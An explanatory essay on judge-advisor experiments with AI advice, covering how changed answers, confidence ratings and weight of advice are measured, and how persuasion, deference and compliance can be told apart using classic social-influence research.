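# Persuaded or merely compliant? What changed answers and confidence ratings show after AI advice

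## How experiments on AI advice work, and the question they leave open

Research on AI advice examines what people do when a computer system offers them an answer but leaves the decision to them. The system may be a statistical model that predicts a person's income from a short profile, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers the same question again. The person is the "judge" because they give the final answer, and the AI is the "advisor".

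People in these experiments often change their answers. It is much harder to tell whether they have changed their minds.

### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a participant in an online study is asked which of these cities lies farthest north: (A) Rome, (B) Madrid, (C) New York or (D) Beijing. She picks A and uses a slider to rate her confidence in that answer at 60%. She then reads the AI's advice, which is that the answer is C, New York, whose winters are much colder than Rome's because it sits at a higher latitude. When the question appears again, she picks C and rates her confidence in the new answer at 60% too.

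That is a complete trial. It leaves behind an initial answer (A), a rating (60%), the advice (C), a final answer (C) and a second rating (60%). Both ratings are of confidence in the chosen answer, meaning how likely she says it is that the answer she has just given is right, so the first is about Rome and the second about New York. Any move from the initial answer toward the advice counts as a revision. A multiple-choice question has no halfway point between A and C, so the only revision open to her is a full move to the advised option, a switch. (She had it right the first time, as it happens. Rome is about one degree farther north than New York.)

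One task in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) followed much the same steps. Online workers read seven facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, picked out the features the explanation had highlighted (a check that they had read it), and gave a new prediction and confidence rating.

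If participants see the AI's advice from the start, researchers can't tell what they would have answered alone, and the participants may not know either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of these, participants answered before seeing the advice, and in four they saw it from the start. A few studies evidently did both.

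Experiments ask for a first confidence rating because it predicts much of how people respond to the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials at the lowest of five confidence levels and in 35.9% at the highest. The trials came from only 27 people, and the analysis was post hoc. But Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found an effect in the same direction in three studies where people estimated the number of coins in a glass. People moved farther toward the advice when they were less sure of their own estimates and when they trusted the advice more. Switching answers is a smaller change for someone who was guessing than for someone who was nearly certain.

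### Where the design came from

The design predates chatbots. Tzioti (2010), in *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, dates the first paper on advice taking to 1986, when Brehmer and Hagafors published work on how a decision maker combines the opinions of several experts, as managers do with their staff. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) named the design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. They saw a gap between research on group decisions, which covered equals who reach a verdict together, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither field covered people who hear advice and then decide alone, such as a patient who consults a doctor or an executive who consults an analyst.

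According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, Sniezek and Buckley wanted to isolate the effect of the advice from the social contact around it. Laboratories took this a long way. In many of the studies that followed, Treffenstädt observes, the advisor was a series of computer-generated numbers or a stock of answers from earlier participants. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gives a sample item: in what year did the Suez Canal open? A participant who had typed 1905 later saw that figure again beside the estimate of "advisor K", 1830, and typed a final estimate. Advisor K was a letter attached to a number, which a computer had drawn from a pool of 50 students' guesses. (With numbers a person can move part of the way, and researchers express how far as the weight of advice.)

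Once experiments had reduced the advisor to a label and a number, researchers could easily replace it with an AI. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave more than 1,100 online workers advice from the same source, the averaged answers of earlier human participants. Half saw the advice under an icon of a person and half under an icon of a computer. The computer label led more people to change their responses when the task was to date a painting, recognise a city or guess an income, while the human label led more people to do so when the task was to spot sarcasm. This pattern matched participants' beliefs about whether humans or computers were better at each task.

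One drawback of this inheritance is that participants rarely seek out the advice they receive. Tzioti distinguishes advice from salesmanship because the decision maker looks for advice and is free to ignore it. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) examined 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that in most laboratory work people have no say in whether they receive advice. The advice comes from an anonymous stranger, participants decide within minutes, and often the only stake is a small payment. A person shown an AI's answer by an experimenter may wonder what the experimenter wants them to do with it, which would not occur to someone who had opened a chatbot to answer their own question.

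### Confidence and calibration

A confidence rating of 60% is a probability estimate. Our participant expects that, over many answers she gives with this much confidence, six in ten will be right. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so she thinks she is doing much better than guessing.

Researchers can check that figure only over many answers, because a single answer, such as Rome, is either right or wrong. They collect all the answers that people rated at 60% and count how many were right. If about 60% were, those people are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. If only 45% were, they are overconfident. Yaniv used an early measure similar to this one. Along with each date, participants gave a low and a high limit that they thought had a 95% chance of enclosing the true year. A well-calibrated person's limits would miss the true year about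 one time in twenty.

Real confidence scales are harder to interpret. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried out 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, on 90 students. The students got 47% right and reported an average confidence of 64.3%. The gap between the two depends on how the slider is read. If the reading is taken as the probability of being right, the gap is about 17 points. But the researchers treat zero on the slider as "entirely unsure", and an entirely unsure person still has an even chance on a two-option question. If *c* is the slider reading as a fraction, the matching probability of being right would be (1 + *c*)/2, which turns 64.3% into about 82% and doubles the gap. Neither gap is a fair estimate of how overconfident people are in general, because Jones and colleagues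 deliberately wrote questions that people tend to get wrong.

Many studies don't measure confidence as a probability. Tsuchiya and Baba used a seven-point scale, which can show that someone feels surer than before, but a rating of 5 doesn't imply any particular rate of correct answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues used one slider running from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other, so a single mark recorded both choice and confidence. Here, "calibration" means the match between people's confidence in their own answers and how often those answers are right, though studies in this literature often use it to mean the match between people's trust in a system and the system's accuracy.

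### Why researchers use wrong advice

In the reverse trial, the participant picks New York, the AI correctly says Rome, and she switches to Rome. She may have followed the AI, or she may have looked at the question again, pictured a map, and worked out the answer herself. When the advice is right, both lead to the same answer.

False advice helps researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking again. Someone who reconsiders the question and pictures the map accurately will choose Rome, so a switch from Rome to New York is hard to explain without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives another reason to include such cases when testing whether people can tell good advice from bad. When the AI is wrong and the user was right, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and dropping it is over-reliance. When the AI is right and the user was wrong, switching is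 correct reliance on the AI and not switching is a failure to use it. If the first answer already agrees with the advice, researchers can't infer anything about reliance, because a person who says Rome, hears Rome and stays with Rome behaves the same way whether she weighed the advice or ignored it.

Some experimenters let the errors arise naturally. Tsuchiya and Baba chose models that were right in exactly 70% of their test cases, so participants met mistakes about as often as they would with a decent but imperfect tool. Other experimenters assign the errors. Jones and colleagues told an LLM to argue as effectively as it could for an answer they gave it, which in the early conversations was always correct for some participants and always false for others. Without feedback on whether their own answers were right, participants came round to the consistently wrong assistant's answer 48% of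 the time and the consistently right one's 38% of the time. If they had tested only the accurate assistant, the researchers might have presented the 38% as people learning from good advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used usually wrong advice for a similar purpose and found that people gave up "I don't know" for answers that were more often incorrect.

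Even when the advice is wrong, people may change their answers for reasons other than the advice. Some switch by chance on a second look, and they do so more often the less sure they were. Jones and colleagues allowed for this with a chance baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is confidence, so a certain person never switches by chance and an entirely unsure one does so half the time. In their first experiment, the last question each participant discussed was chosen for low confidence, and its baseline averaged 40%. A switching rate of 45% on that question would have been very little evidence that the advice had an effect. A wrong answer can also be tempting in itself, and a comparison group that answers twice without advice controls for this better than the baseline does. The method also requires deception. Jones and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the study involved some, and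 gave them the correct answers afterwards.

### One record, several states of mind

With false advice and a suitable comparison group, a researcher can be fairly sure that the AI caused our participant to change her answer from A to C. But the change doesn't show what she now thinks about New York. She may have been persuaded, either because she found the argument about cold winters a good one or because she ignored the argument and deferred to the AI, supposing that it would know geography. Or she may have complied, still believing the answer is Rome but clicking C because it seemed to be the expected answer or because arguing with the AI over a quiz question didn't seem worth the trouble.

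Researchers have given this movement different names. Jones and colleagues score a switch as "persuader success". *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance a person moves toward a machine's estimate as a measure of trust. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, it counts as reliance. The names suggest different things about the person's mind, but the measurements are nearly the same. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or an attitude. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

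This ambiguity predates AI. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) concluded from their experiments that people take advice partly to improve their judgments, partly to accept help, and partly to share responsibility when an error would be serious. Only the first reason requires thinking that the advice is good.

Asking participants what they thought of the advisor doesn't answer the question either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much money to give to charity judged LLM advisors more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But people who had talked to an LLM donated no differently from those who had talked to a human or to nobody.

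The difference between persuasion and compliance may not matter for the decision at hand, but it can affect later ones. Love and colleagues give the example of a radiographer who uses a computer aid to diagnose a tumour. They argue that the diagnosis matters far more than anything she might report about the aid, because it determines the treatment. They are right about that patient. But suppose the aid wrongly labelled a shadow harmless and the radiographer went along with it. If she did so against her own judgment, because the hospital expects agreement, she will probably read similar shadows as she always has once the aid is switched off. If she now believes such shadows are harmless, she will repeat the mistake on scans she reads without the aid, and she may teach it to a trainee.

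Participants who gave the same wrong answer may also respond differently to a correction. Suppose the developer announces that the model in our quiz is unreliable on geography. A participant who chose New York only because the AI said so no longer has a reason to believe it, and should move back toward Rome. One who accepted the argument about winters still has that argument, and would need to be told that western Europe is unusually mild for its latitude. One who answered New York without believing it has no false belief to correct.

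## What persuasion, deference and compliance mean

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people can give the same wrong answer in very different states of mind. The clearest early evidence came from a classroom experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines. Most of the terms for describing changed answers date from the same few years. Psychologists coined them to describe people under pressure from other people, so the terms need some adjustment to fit someone taking advice from an AI.

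### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a male college student in a group and asked everyone in turn to say which of three lines matched a standard line in length. The student didn't know that the others were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, and he heard nearly all their answers before giving his own. The right answer was obvious, since people who wrote down their judgments independently erred on only 0.7% of these trials. The 123 students who heard the majority erred on 36.8%, though about a quarter of them never went along with it.

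Asch interviewed each student straight afterwards and described three groups, who had yielded at the level of perception, judgment or action. The first group, a very few students, insisted that they had only reported what they saw. Asch thought they were sincere but doubted that the lines had really looked different to them. He thought they had probably become confused and adopted the majority's judgment without noticing. The second group saw the lines correctly but gave the majority's answer because they decided that so many people could hardly all be wrong. "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right," one of them explained. Yielding in judgment is a form of deference, since these students believed the answer because of who had given it. The third group thought the majority was wrong but gave its answer anyway because they couldn't bear to stand out, which is compliance.

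The students Asch studied didn't always fit one category. The one he presents as a classic case of yielding in action said he had felt definitely right. Yet he also said he followed the group both because he was probably wrong and because he didn't want to make a fool of himself.

Conversely, some students came to think that the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw, because they thought the experiment required it. An 18-year-old who yielded only once told Asch that the others were probably right. Someone who receives AI advice can likewise change their belief without changing their answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the advice had no effect.

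All of this relies on the students' own accounts, which were unreliable. Asch asked 58 of them how often they had answered against their own first choice, and their estimates were too low by an average of four. He suspected that this was mostly because they were unwilling to admit how often they had done it.

### Motives and outcomes

Leon Festinger's *An Analysis of Compliant Behavior* (1953) distinguishes public compliance with private acceptance, where a person goes along with others and also agrees with them, from public compliance without private acceptance, where the person only goes along. Festinger expected people to comply without accepting when they faced punishment for refusing and couldn't leave. His terms describe what a person ends up saying and thinking.

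Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of social influence by their motives. Under informational influence, a person takes what someone else says as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what someone else expects to be on good terms with them. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say something they disbelieve to agree with their friends, or learn a fact from an opponent they have no wish to agree with.

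Deutsch and Gerard tried to vary the normative part alone. They gave New York University students Asch's task in two series, with 24 misleading trials in all. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction when they answered aloud beside three accomplices, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. In another version the partitions stayed up, but the experimenters promised Broadway tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors. The average more than doubled, to 12.47, apparently because the prize turned strangers into a team. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, feeling an obligation to the others, and nobody did in the matching condition without a prize.

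Deutsch and Gerard attributed the errors that students still made behind the partitions at least largely to informational influence. Normative influence may have caused some of them, because many students hadn't realised that the others couldn't identify their answers. Deutsch and Gerard also considered a case much closer to AI advice. Suppose you judge which of two lines is longer, and a measuring instrument that has always been reliable gives a different result. You might well change your mind, and they thought nobody could call this normative influence "except in the most indirect sense".

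The indirect sense may matter in experiments with an AI, because participants may wonder what the researcher wants them to do with its advice. One student in Asch's experiments said he gave in once, his only error, partly because he pictured a dip in the graph of results and wanted to improve the experimenter's data. A chatbot that replies politely in full sentences is also less like a ruler than anything Deutsch and Gerard had in mind.

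The usual view is that normative influence leads to compliance and informational influence leads to acceptance. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence "normally" results in private acceptance, and according to course material from Lumen Learning, normative influence "frequently" results in public compliance. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) write that compliance and acceptance "are thought to arise primarily" from normative and informational influence respectively. These hedges are right because the pairing is a hypothesis about causes, which a definition can't settle.

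There is some evidence against a strict version. In *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) asked students and other volunteers how far they agreed that killing and eating animals is part of human nature, then showed them two approving or disapproving comments. The comments supposedly came from anonymous members of their group, but a computer had assigned them at random. Nobody could punish or reward anyone, yet the comments affected the opinions people gave in an anonymous survey up to two weeks later. Approval and disapproval are clearly normative pressures, and here they seem to have changed private opinions. However, the researchers had expected one approving and one disapproving comment to cancel out, and this mixture had the strongest influence. A stranger's disapproval is also weak evidence that one is mistaken, so some of the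 influence may have been informational.

The hypothesis is hard to test partly because researchers assume it in their measurements. Sowden and colleagues had participants listen to three accomplices judge shades of grey, then give their own judgements, sometimes aloud and sometimes by typing an answer that the others couldn't see. They treat conformity in the typed answers as a sign of informational influence, and informational influence as a sign of acceptance. That is a sensible working assumption, but someone who types the group's answer unseen may only be betting that the group is more likely to be right. Researchers who count her answer as acceptance can't test whether she accepts it.

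### Kelman's three processes

Herbert Kelman, another psychologist of the period, began with the two outcomes and found he needed a third category. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) he recalls his doctoral experiment, in which seventh-grade students heard a talk about comic books that went against their views and then wrote essays on the subject. Some were firmly instructed to side with the speaker and promised a reward for doing so. They agreed with the speaker most often in their essays, but students with a freer choice changed their opinions more on a later questionnaire. So public agreement and private change had different causes. But Kelman was troubled by cases such as religious converts and the victims of "brainwashing", who believed what they professed but whose belief still depended heavily on outside support.

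*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguishes three processes of social influence. In compliance, a person goes along with others to get a favourable reaction from them, and does so only while those others can observe the behaviour. In identification, a person takes over a view to keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and the view lasts as long as that relationship is on their mind. In internalization, a person adopts a view because it fits their own values, and the view no longer depends on whoever proposed it.

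Kelman tested the scheme on Black college freshmen, who heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only when the students thought he would see their answers. The attractive speaker's influence appeared when something reminded them of him. The credible speaker's influence appeared whether or not either condition was met.

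Kelman's terms are awkward to apply to AI advice because each combines a motive with an outcome. Someone who submits an AI's answer to save time isn't seeking a favourable reaction, so she isn't complying in Kelman's sense, whether or not she believes it. His scheme also has no separate category for deference. Kelman links a credible source to internalization, and internalization to independence from the source. But a person who defers to a reliable AI will hold her belief when nobody is watching and when she isn't thinking about the AI, as Kelman's students did with the credible speaker, even though the belief still depends on the AI's reputation.

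### Definitions for AI advice

For a question with a right answer, it helps to define the states by probabilities. Let *b* be a person's belief in the advised answer, the probability she gives it whether or not she chose it. Persuasion is the rise in *b* that the advice causes:

persuasion = *b* after the advice − *b* after a second look without the advice

Nobody can observe both terms in one person, so the second has to come from a comparison group that answers twice without advice.

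Persuasion can come about in two ways, which *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates with everyday cases. One is deference, as when we believe that there are more than four phases of matter because a prominent physicist tells us so. The other is conviction by reasons, as when a friend points out that a heavy mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved ride to work. We can see for ourselves that the friend is right, even if the friend has no special knowledge of bicycles.

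Compliance is switching to the advised answer without coming to think it the most likely one. The motive can be anything, including politeness, boredom or a wish to help the researcher. Someone can comply and also be partly persuaded. For example, advice might raise the probability a person assigns to New York from 20% to 35%, while she still assigns 50% to Rome. If she then answers New York to avoid an argument, she is complying, even though the advice has somewhat persuaded her.

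### Believing an answer and acting on it

One of Asch's students briefly considered "the policy of agreeing with them and reserving my judgment". He decided against it, but it was a perfectly coherent idea, and philosophers later worked out a distinction that fits it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers the matter. Acceptance is a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think. We can't choose what to feel is true, but we can choose our premises. A defence lawyer may privately believe that her client is guilty and still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that he is innocent. (This is close to the opposite of Festinger's private acceptance, which does involve belief.)

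Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), adds that what we accept can vary with our purpose while our beliefs stay the same. Someone planning a building project has a range of estimates for the total cost. When deciding whether he can afford it, he prudently takes for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range. If a friend asked him to bet on the actual cost, he would choose a lower figure.

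People can have good reason to treat an AI's answers this way. Suppose a user gets half of all geography questions right, her assistant gets 70% right, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. She will score best by always submitting its answer, even when she has no view of her own. If it says New York is farther north than Rome, she might accept that for the quiz and suspend judgment on whether it is true. Under the definition above, this is compliance because she gives the answer without believing it, but it is neither timid nor insincere.

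If someone pressed her for a probability, she might well reply "70%, I suppose", and her belief in the answer would then have risen through deference. A harder case is a user who still feels that the answer is Rome but has learned not to trust such feelings. Cohen could describe her as believing Rome and accepting New York. An economist who identifies belief with willingness to bet would say she believes New York, because she would bet on it. Most experiments measure something closer to the economist's notion, because they ask for probabilities or pay for correct answers, and neither method detects a feeling the person has decided to ignore.

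### Four people who switch

Four people see the question about which city lies farthest north. Each starts by giving Rome 60%, New York 20%, and Madrid and Beijing 10% each. The AI assistant answers New York, giving the argument about cold winters, and all four switch to that answer. Marta finds the argument convincing. Owen skips the argument but trusts the assistant because it has a good record. Ilse doesn't want to disagree with the assistant in front of the researcher. Tariq has no strong view of the assistant and submits New York because he thinks it is slightly more likely to be right.

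| Person | Why they switched | Belief in Rome afterwards | Belief in New York afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | The argument | 19% | 75% |
| Owen | The track record | 19% | 75% |
| Ilse | To avoid a clash | 60% | 20% |
| Tariq | The better bet | 41% | 45% |

The figures for Owen and Tariq follow from how reliable each thinks the assistant is. Say that it is right with probability *r* and that, when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong cities. If the right answer is New York, it will name New York with probability *r*. If the right answer is Rome, it will name New York with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Multiplying these by the starting beliefs gives the new odds of New York against Rome:

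(0.2 × *r*) ÷ (0.6 × (1 − *r*)/3) = *r*/(1 − *r*)

Owen thinks the assistant is right 80% of the time, so his odds are 4 to 1 in favour of New York. Allowing for the small chance that the answer is Madrid or Beijing, he is 75% confident in New York. Tariq thinks the assistant is right only 52% of the time, so he puts New York barely ahead.

Ilse is clearly complying. Her belief hasn't moved, and she would go back to Rome if nobody could see her answer. Marta and Owen have both clearly been persuaded, but their probabilities are identical and so can't show that Marta followed the reasons while Owen deferred. Telling them apart requires asking what each would have done in other circumstances. Marta would have found the same argument convincing from a stranger, and Owen would have followed the same assistant without any argument. Landes and colleagues, among others, have run experiments on this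 principle.

Cases can fall anywhere between Marta's and Owen's. Marta can judge for herself whether colder winters suggest a more northerly city. But if she has never been to New York, she may be taking the AI's word that its winters are colder, in which case her conviction rests partly on deference. A fluent explanation might also convince her by making the assistant seem knowledgeable, without her weighing what it says. Landes and colleagues note that people can change their minds partly because of a friend's reasons and partly because they trust the friend.

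Tariq is harder to classify. His belief in New York has more than doubled through deference, so the advice has persuaded him. But he still thinks New York is more likely wrong than right, and few people would say he believes it. He accepts it for the quiz, where he has to choose something and there is no penalty for a mistake. If he could answer "I don't know", he might. If he had thought the assistant was right 49% of the time instead of 52%, he would have ended with New York at 42% and Rome at 44%. He would then have kept his first answer, and a researcher would have recorded no switch.

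### Other uses of "compliance"

"Compliance" has other meanings in the research. In studies of automation, following Joachim Meyer's work on warning systems in the early 2000s, compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means holding off while the alarm is silent. A pilot who climbs at a terrain warning complies in this sense even if she is sure there is a mountain ahead. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) reviews a tradition in which compliance means agreeing to a request. A typical topic there is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for something small first and something larger later.

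The use of "compliance" most likely to mislead appears in studies of persuasion by language models. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) counts participants as complying when they choose the answer their persuader was promoting. By that count Marta, Owen, Ilse and Tariq all complied, though only Ilse gave an answer she thought less likely to be right than her first.

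## What a revised answer measures

When the answer to a question is a number, researchers express how far a person moved toward the advice as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an AI says 200, and her final answer is 130. The guess and the advice differ by 100, and she moved 30 toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had kept her first answer and 1 if she had adopted the AI's. The switching rates in multiple-choice experiments are averages of the same quantity, except that each person can only score 0 or 1.

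All the terms in the formula are answers. To get from them to what she believes, we need an assumption about how she turned her beliefs into a final answer. The most convenient one is that she pooled the two estimates as accurately as possible. If her errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

*V*(own) ÷ (*V*(own) + *V*(adviser))

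where *V* is the average squared error of each one's estimates. Two equally good estimators should therefore meet halfway, at 0.5. Someone who follows this rule and moves only 30% must think the adviser's average squared error is 7/3 of her own, which makes the adviser's typical error about one and a half times the size of hers.

Even if she does follow the rule, the weight only shows how she rates the adviser compared with herself. Love and colleagues, who use the distance people move to measure trust, acknowledge that it captures only "relative trust". A participant who thinks she and the AI are equally good at counting sweets will move halfway, whether she thinks they are both very good or both very bad.

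### Typical averages

On average, people move less than halfway toward the advice. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 129 independent samples, with 17,296 participants, and found an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). This shortfall from 0.5 is usually called egocentric discounting, because people seem to give their own estimates extra credit for being their own.

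The narrow interval is for the average, but individual results vary far more. The meta-analysis estimates that the true weights have a variance of 0.012 within studies and 0.015 between them, for a combined standard deviation of about 0.16. If the true weights follow a bell curve, around a third fall below 0.23 or above 0.55. The true average may also be somewhat below 0.39, since Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature.

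Descriptions of the adviser explained some of the variation. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The difference can be much larger within a single experiment. In Wang and Du's coin-counting studies, the average weight was 0.51 for an adviser introduced as trained and capable and 0.20 for one introduced as an untrained person of average accuracy. Weights therefore respond to what people think of the source, as they should if they reflect belief.

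How far people moved also depended on the kind of question. When the adviser was described neutrally, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on matters of opinion or forecasting. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a wish for social harmony may be part of the reason. But people forecasting a share price also have good reason to doubt their own number.

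### The same average from different people

Ten people each guess 100 and then see AI advice of 200. If all ten finish at 130, the average weight on the advice is 0.3. If seven stay at 100 and three go to 200, the average is again 0.3, though nobody has moved 30% of the way. The same average can come from everyone making a small concession or from most people ignoring the AI while a few adopt its answer.

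Jack Soll and Richard Larrick drew attention to this problem in 2009 with experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the average salaries of business school graduates. As Love and colleagues recount, the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. People were evidently choosing one of the two estimates on some questions and averaging them on others. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, makes the same point about the meta-analytic average of 0.39, which doesn't mean that people consistently move 39% of the way towards the advice. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three earlier studies, one of them on people's use of algorithms, and found three peaks in each. In his model, a person first decides quickly whether to choose one estimate outright, and makes the extra effort to work out a compromise only if she doesn't.

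In contrast, when the adviser was a machine, Love and colleagues found no peaks at 0 and 1 in the raw weights. Their 89 participants judged what shares of a display were blue and orange, marked the answer on a slider, saw a recommendation and marked a second answer. Peaks appeared only after the usual data cleaning, which recorded every weight below 0 as 0 and every weight above 1 as 1. This changed the 26% of responses that lay outside that range.

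This doesn't account for the earlier peaks. Only 4.6% of Soll and Larrick's responses lay outside the range, while the peaks at 0 and 1 held about 10% each. Love's participants also made more than a hundred near-identical judgments and saw the right answer after each one, which made it unusually easy to settle on a steady policy. Most of them seem to have averaged, though the researchers inferred this partly from looking at plots. They formally compared three models of how a person's movement depends on the distance to the advice, but none was a mixture of keeping the first answer and adopting the advice.

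How people combine two estimates can also depend on whether one of them is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

### What a compromise can mean

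Someone whose final answer is 150 sometimes, but not always, believes that the true number is about 150. Suppose Nadia has to say how many tea bags a box contains. She remembers 100, the AI says 200, and she knows that the brand sells only those two sizes. If she answers 150, she has given a number that she is certain is wrong.

She might still have a sensible reason for answering 150. Suppose she now thinks the box is equally likely to hold 100 or 200. Answering 150 guarantees an error of 50, whereas answering 100 or 200 gives her an even chance of being exactly right or 100 out. If she particularly dislikes large errors, 150 is the safest answer. She would be hedging between two possibilities, but her answer would have the same weight of 0.5 as that of someone who sincerely thinks the box holds 150.

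How far Nadia should hedge depends on how she measures error. Let *p* be the probability she gives to 200, with the rest on 100. To minimize her average squared error, she should answer 100 + 100*p*, which gives a weight of *p*. To minimize her average absolute error, she should answer 100 when *p* is below one half and 200 when it is above. If *p* rises from 49% to 51%, her weight rises from 0.49 to 0.51 under the first policy and from 0 to 1 under the second.

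Payment schemes can unintentionally push people toward one policy or the other. Wang and Du gave their participants an extra notebook for an estimate within 10% of the true number of coins. Under that rule Nadia should never say 150, because it wins nothing whether the box holds 100 or 200. Peaks at 0 and 1 could therefore come partly from people whose beliefs moved moderately but who had nothing to gain from a compromise. A person may also split the difference out of politeness, with no thought of accuracy.

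Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking for more than one number, for example by having people spread 100 points over the possible answers. Nadia would put half her points on 100 and half on 200, while someone who believed the answer was 150 would put most of theirs near 150.

### Where the ratio misleads

The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial answer, so Wang and Du had to treat between 0.67% and 4.64% of their weights as missing. This excludes the trials in which advice might have reassured people most.

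Small gaps between the first answer and the advice cause a related problem. If Nadia says 100 and the AI says 102, a final answer of 103 gives a weight of 1.5, and a final answer of 99 gives −0.5. If the AI says 200, the same final answers give weights of 0.03 and −0.01. A slip of the mouse can therefore look like enthusiasm or defiance when the gap is small. Love and colleagues think this is why so many of their weights fell outside the 0 to 1 range, since participants used a slider and many recommendations were close to participants' first answers.

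Cutting off the stray values distorts the averages. Suppose ten people first guess 100, ignore advice of 200, and then give slightly different second guesses, five of 110 and five of 90. Their raw weights average zero. But if the researcher records the five negative weights as 0 and keeps the five positive ones at 0.1, the average becomes 0.05. Bailey and colleagues point out that this biases results toward finding that people take advice. They don't think it is usually a serious problem, because most final answers fall between the first answer and the advice. It would matter more in a study of an unpopular adviser, where some people might deliberately move away from the advice.

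Second thoughts are harder to deal with because they don't produce odd-looking values. In the Suez Canal question from Yaniv's experiment, a participant guessed 1905 and saw advice of 1830. The canal opened in 1869. If she had disregarded the advice, thought again about the history of steamships and changed her guess to 1880, her weight of advice would have been 25 ÷ 75, or 0.33, which is typical. Whenever the correct answer and the advice lie on the same side of the first guess, a participant who improves her answer without using the advice will appear to have used it.

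As with switches, the remedy is a comparison without advice, which Love and colleagues included in 20% of their trials. To correct the weight, a researcher can calculate the same weight for people who saw no advice, using the advice they would have been shown. If that advice was 200 and they moved from 100 to 110 on their second try, their weight is 0.1. If people who did see the advice have a weight of 0.3, only 0.2 of it is due to the advice.

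### Useless numbers

A retest without advice still doesn't show why the advice had an effect. Any number might have had the same effect. People's estimates drift toward whatever number they have just considered, even if it came from a wheel of fortune or the last digits of their own Social Security number. Psychologists have known about this effect, called anchoring, for decades.

In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave people advice that was introduced as useless, and people still moved their answers toward it. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how much people had intended to use the advice, and anchoring pulled answers toward the advice equally strongly whatever its quality. *Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, a thesis from Durham University, found that people couldn't reliably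 tell beneficial advice from spurious advice and found it mentally demanding to try.

So a weight above zero doesn't prove that someone gave the adviser any credit. Some of the 32% movement toward poorly regarded advisers in the meta-analysis may come from anchoring, although most of those advisers were supposed to be novices, and few people would think a novice's guess worthless.

Anchoring fits neither persuasion nor compliance. Suppose a person estimates 100, sees an uninformative 200 from a source she has been told to ignore, and changes her estimate to 130. She may sincerely believe the new figure, in which case she isn't complying. But she hasn't assessed any reasons, and she isn't deferring to the source. Her answer has moved toward the advice, but she may be as certain as before that 200 is wrong.

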